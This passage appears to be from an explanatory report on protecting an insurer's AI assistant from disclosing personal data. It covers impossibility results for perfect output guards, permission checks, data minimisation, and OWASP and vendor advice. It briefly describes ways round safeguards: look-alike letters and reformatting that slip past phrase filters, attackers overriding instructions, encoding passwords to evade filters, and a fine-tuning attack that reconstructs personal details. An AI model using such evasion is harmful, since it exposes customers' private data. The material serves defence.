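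### Policies that no program can enforce perfectly

Amer and colleagues prove that for some policies, under certain assumptions about the model, every check makes mistakes. Measured error rates alone cannot show this, because they do not rule out a better check that makes none.

A policy here is a set of forbidden texts. It is decidable if there is a program that always finishes and correctly reports whether any given text is forbidden. Amer and colleagues call an output check a guard, and a perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The theorem covers models that can produce every finite text, each from some prompt and some sequence of random choices. For such a model, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

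One direction is simple, because a program that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other, suppose that somebody has a perfect guard. They could then decide whether any text *w* is forbidden:

1. Go through all pairs of a prompt and a sequence of random choices in a fixed order, running the model on each until it produces *w*. The search always ends, because every text is a possible output.
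2. Give the guard *w* and the prompt that produced it.
3. Accept the guard's verdict, which is correct because the guard is perfect.

These steps decide the policy. If the policy is undecidable, the perfect guard therefore cannot exist.

In that case, every guard misclassifies infinitely many texts. If a guard misclassified only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and get a perfect guard. For the same reason, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

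Some policies on computer programs are undecidable. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program never touches the insurer's customer database, and we add a line at the end that deletes the database. The new program deletes the database only if the original one stops. A guard that could always tell from a program's text whether it would delete the database could therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. Amer and colleagues show that a policy forbidding all false statements of arithmetic and no true ones is also undecidable.

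A program can enforce a ban on particular phrases exactly, for example by blocking any answer that contains "030 23125 014". But it would pass the same phone number written as "+49 30 23125014", and a ban on "Vogt" would pass the name written with a Cyrillic "о", which looks identical. OWASP notes that standard text normalisation leaves such look-alike letters unchanged. So an insurer can enforce a rule perfectly and still disclose the number, because the rule covers less than the insurer intended.

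The theorem does not establish how often errors occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks all forbidden outputs and wrongly blocks permitted ones at an arbitrarily low rate. This guard passes only a finite list of permitted texts that covers nearly all of the traffic. The guard exists mathematically, but if the policy is undecidable, no general procedure can compile its list.

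Real assistants also stop at a maximum length, so the theorem does not apply to them. They have finitely many possible outputs, and a table listing the correct verdict for each would be a perfect guard. That table would be far too large to build, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of exactly 100 tokens. A smaller perfect guard might exist for some policies, and the paper does not rule it out. For an insurer, the error rates measured on existing detectors are a much better reason than this theorem to add other protections.

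Low error rates on ordinary traffic are not enough when somebody is trying to defeat the check. If a share *α* of requests comes from attackers, they succeed with probability *σ*, and each success costs at least *λ*, the expected loss per request is at least

*α* × *σ* × *λ*.

Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker who gets past the check half the time, and each successful attack costs the insurer 200 euros. The insurer then loses at least 10,000 euros per million requests, even if the check makes no mistakes on the other requests. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy specify a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it assumes.

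Controlling actions can be easier than judging text. A monitor can stop a program whenever its next action is on a list of forbidden actions, such as opening another customer's file. It makes no errors if it observes every action and can stop each one in time.

### How a permission check would have protected Lena Vogt

In the insurer's system, each claims file could carry the account number of the customer it belongs to. Suppose the person asking about the burst pipe is logged in as customer 4471 and Vogt is customer 2093. With a permission check, the search goes as follows:

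1. The system takes the number 4471 from the login.
2. It limits the search to general documents, such as the policy terms, and files belonging to customer 4471.
3. The search finds Source 1. It does not consider Source 2, which belongs to customer 2093.
4. The model receives the question and Source 1.

The model cannot copy Vogt's name or number from a file that it never received, so sentence (c) does not appear. Her details are also absent from the prompt, the reasoning trace and the logs. The check works however the customer words the question, and it does not have to recognise a telephone number.

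AWS distinguishes authorising a user from authorising data. Logging in establishes that the customer may use the assistant, but the insurer still needs a rule for which records the assistant may open on that customer's behalf. An assistant that can open the whole archive and relies on an instruction such as "do not discuss other customers" has only user authorisation.

The permission check would not have changed sentences (b) and (d), because Source 1 was the right document and the customer was entitled to read it. The model still got the deadline wrong and invented the exclusion.

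### What other early protections prevent

A permission check deals with one route by which a fault can enter an answer. Other protections cover the rest.

| Protection | Failure it prevents | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting less data | Disclosure of details that nobody needed to store | The remaining data can leak |
| Removing personal data before training | Disclosure from the model's memory | The detector used for removal misses some |
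| Checking permissions before retrieval | Disclosure of other people's records | Records filed under the wrong account |
| Vetting sources | Faithful copies of false or tampered text | Mistakes that the reviewer overlooks |
| Training the model | Some inventions and careless disclosures | The model still makes them sometimes |
| Human review | Errors that require judgement or outside facts | Rushed or uninformed approval |

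Collecting less data is the only one of these that protects against every kind of leak, because nobody can disclose a record that does not exist. The claims note about Vogt's pipe did not need her telephone number if the insurer already had it in her customer record. Without the number, a leaked note would have revealed her name and the date but not how to reach her.

Removing data before training matters because a trained model has no permission system. A company can restrict a file to three employees, but if it trains a model on the file, everyone who uses the model may be able to extract its contents. OWASP makes the same point about access rights. The risk applies to small datasets as well as huge collections of web text. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, trained models on small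 sets of medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details, then used a person's name to try to recover details such as their email address or date of birth. Knowing a little about the person's situation made the attack considerably more successful. The attack requires the model's token probabilities, which ordinary chat users do not get.

Training a model to protect private data, or to report when its sources don't contain an answer, makes errors less common. Written instructions take less work than training but are less effective. According to OWASP, telling a model not to disclose data is not enough by itself, because attackers can override that instruction with their own.

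An employee can use knowledge that the programs lack. A pharmacist, for example, might ask the woman who the painkillers are for. But Amer and colleagues argue that a human approval step alone is not responsible oversight. The reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to refuse. An insurance employee who sees only sentence (d) and an "approve" button cannot tell whether the policy excludes old pipes. The employee could probably find out if the policy were open beside the sentence, and would also need permission to stop the answer.

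### What only an output check can catch

Output checks are most clearly needed for errors that arise while the model is writing. Even if every earlier protection had worked, the model could still have written "60 days" in sentence (b). That figure was not in the system before then, so only a check on the finished text could find it.

A permission check on retrieval cannot block a telephone number that comes from the model's memory, because the system never retrieved it. OWASP calls output filtering "a uniquely important control" for AI systems for this reason, and because it works independently of the instructions in the prompt.

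An output check is also one of the few protections available to a company that uses somebody else's model. An insurer that rents a model over the internet cannot retrain the model or remove data from its training set, but it can inspect the model's answers. It can add the check in days and replace it when a better one appears.

Finally, the check can reveal that an earlier protection has failed, as the flag on Vogt's number did for the search.

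Combining the protections lets fewer disclosures through. In the earlier example of a million answers, 5,000 disclosed personal data and a check with 90% recall let 500 of them through. If a permission check first prevented 99% of the disclosures, only 50 would reach the output check and about five would reach customers, assuming those 50 are as easy to detect as the original 5,000. Nearly all of the output check's flags would then be false alarms, so the insurer might prefer masking to blocking.

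### What OWASP and the makers of detectors advise

OWASP describes output filtering as a "final safeguard" for cases where access controls and instructions have failed. It says that filters miss data that does not match known patterns, have trouble with disclosures that depend on context, and can disrupt a system by blocking legitimate output. An attacker may also get the model to encode a password so that the filter does not recognise it. OWASP advises operators to assume that some attacks using planted instructions will get past the filters, and to limit the damage those attacks can do. It also states that filtering inputs and outputs does not replace access control.

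*LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, an entry in OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, concentrates on protections that apply before the model answers. It recommends removing sensitive data before training, giving each user or process only the access it needs, restricting the model's data sources and letting users keep their data out of training. It does not recommend scanning finished answers for personal data. The entry lists keeping sensitive information away from the model first. It does not rank its measures by importance, although SC Media, a security news outlet, reports that OWASP considers this one the most critical defence.

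OWASP (2026) replaced that list on 3 August 2026. Disclosure of sensitive information is still second, while improper output handling, which means passing on a model's output without enough validation, is tenth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. It was fifth in the 2025 list. The list ranks risks by importance, so the drop does not mean that output checks work badly. OWASP also maps the new list to related topics in frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency, but this mapping is not a NIST statement about how far to rely on output checks.

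The makers of detectors give similar advice. OpenAI calls Privacy Filter "one component in a broader privacy-by-design system" and says it is neither an anonymisation tool nor a certificate of compliance. It warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references, particularly in short texts, and says human review is important in legal, medical and financial work. Both warnings apply to an insurer's short answers about claims. AWS mentions output monitoring alongside using anonymised data, training models to remove personal data, and filtering requests that might draw out sensitive information.

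A company that sells or publishes a detector has a legal interest in warning customers not to rely on it alone, so these statements are weaker evidence than the measured error rates, but they still affect how an insurer should use the product. OpenAI intends Privacy Filter for training data, search indexes and logs as well as for review, so the insurer could run the same detector on its claims notes before the assistant searches them.
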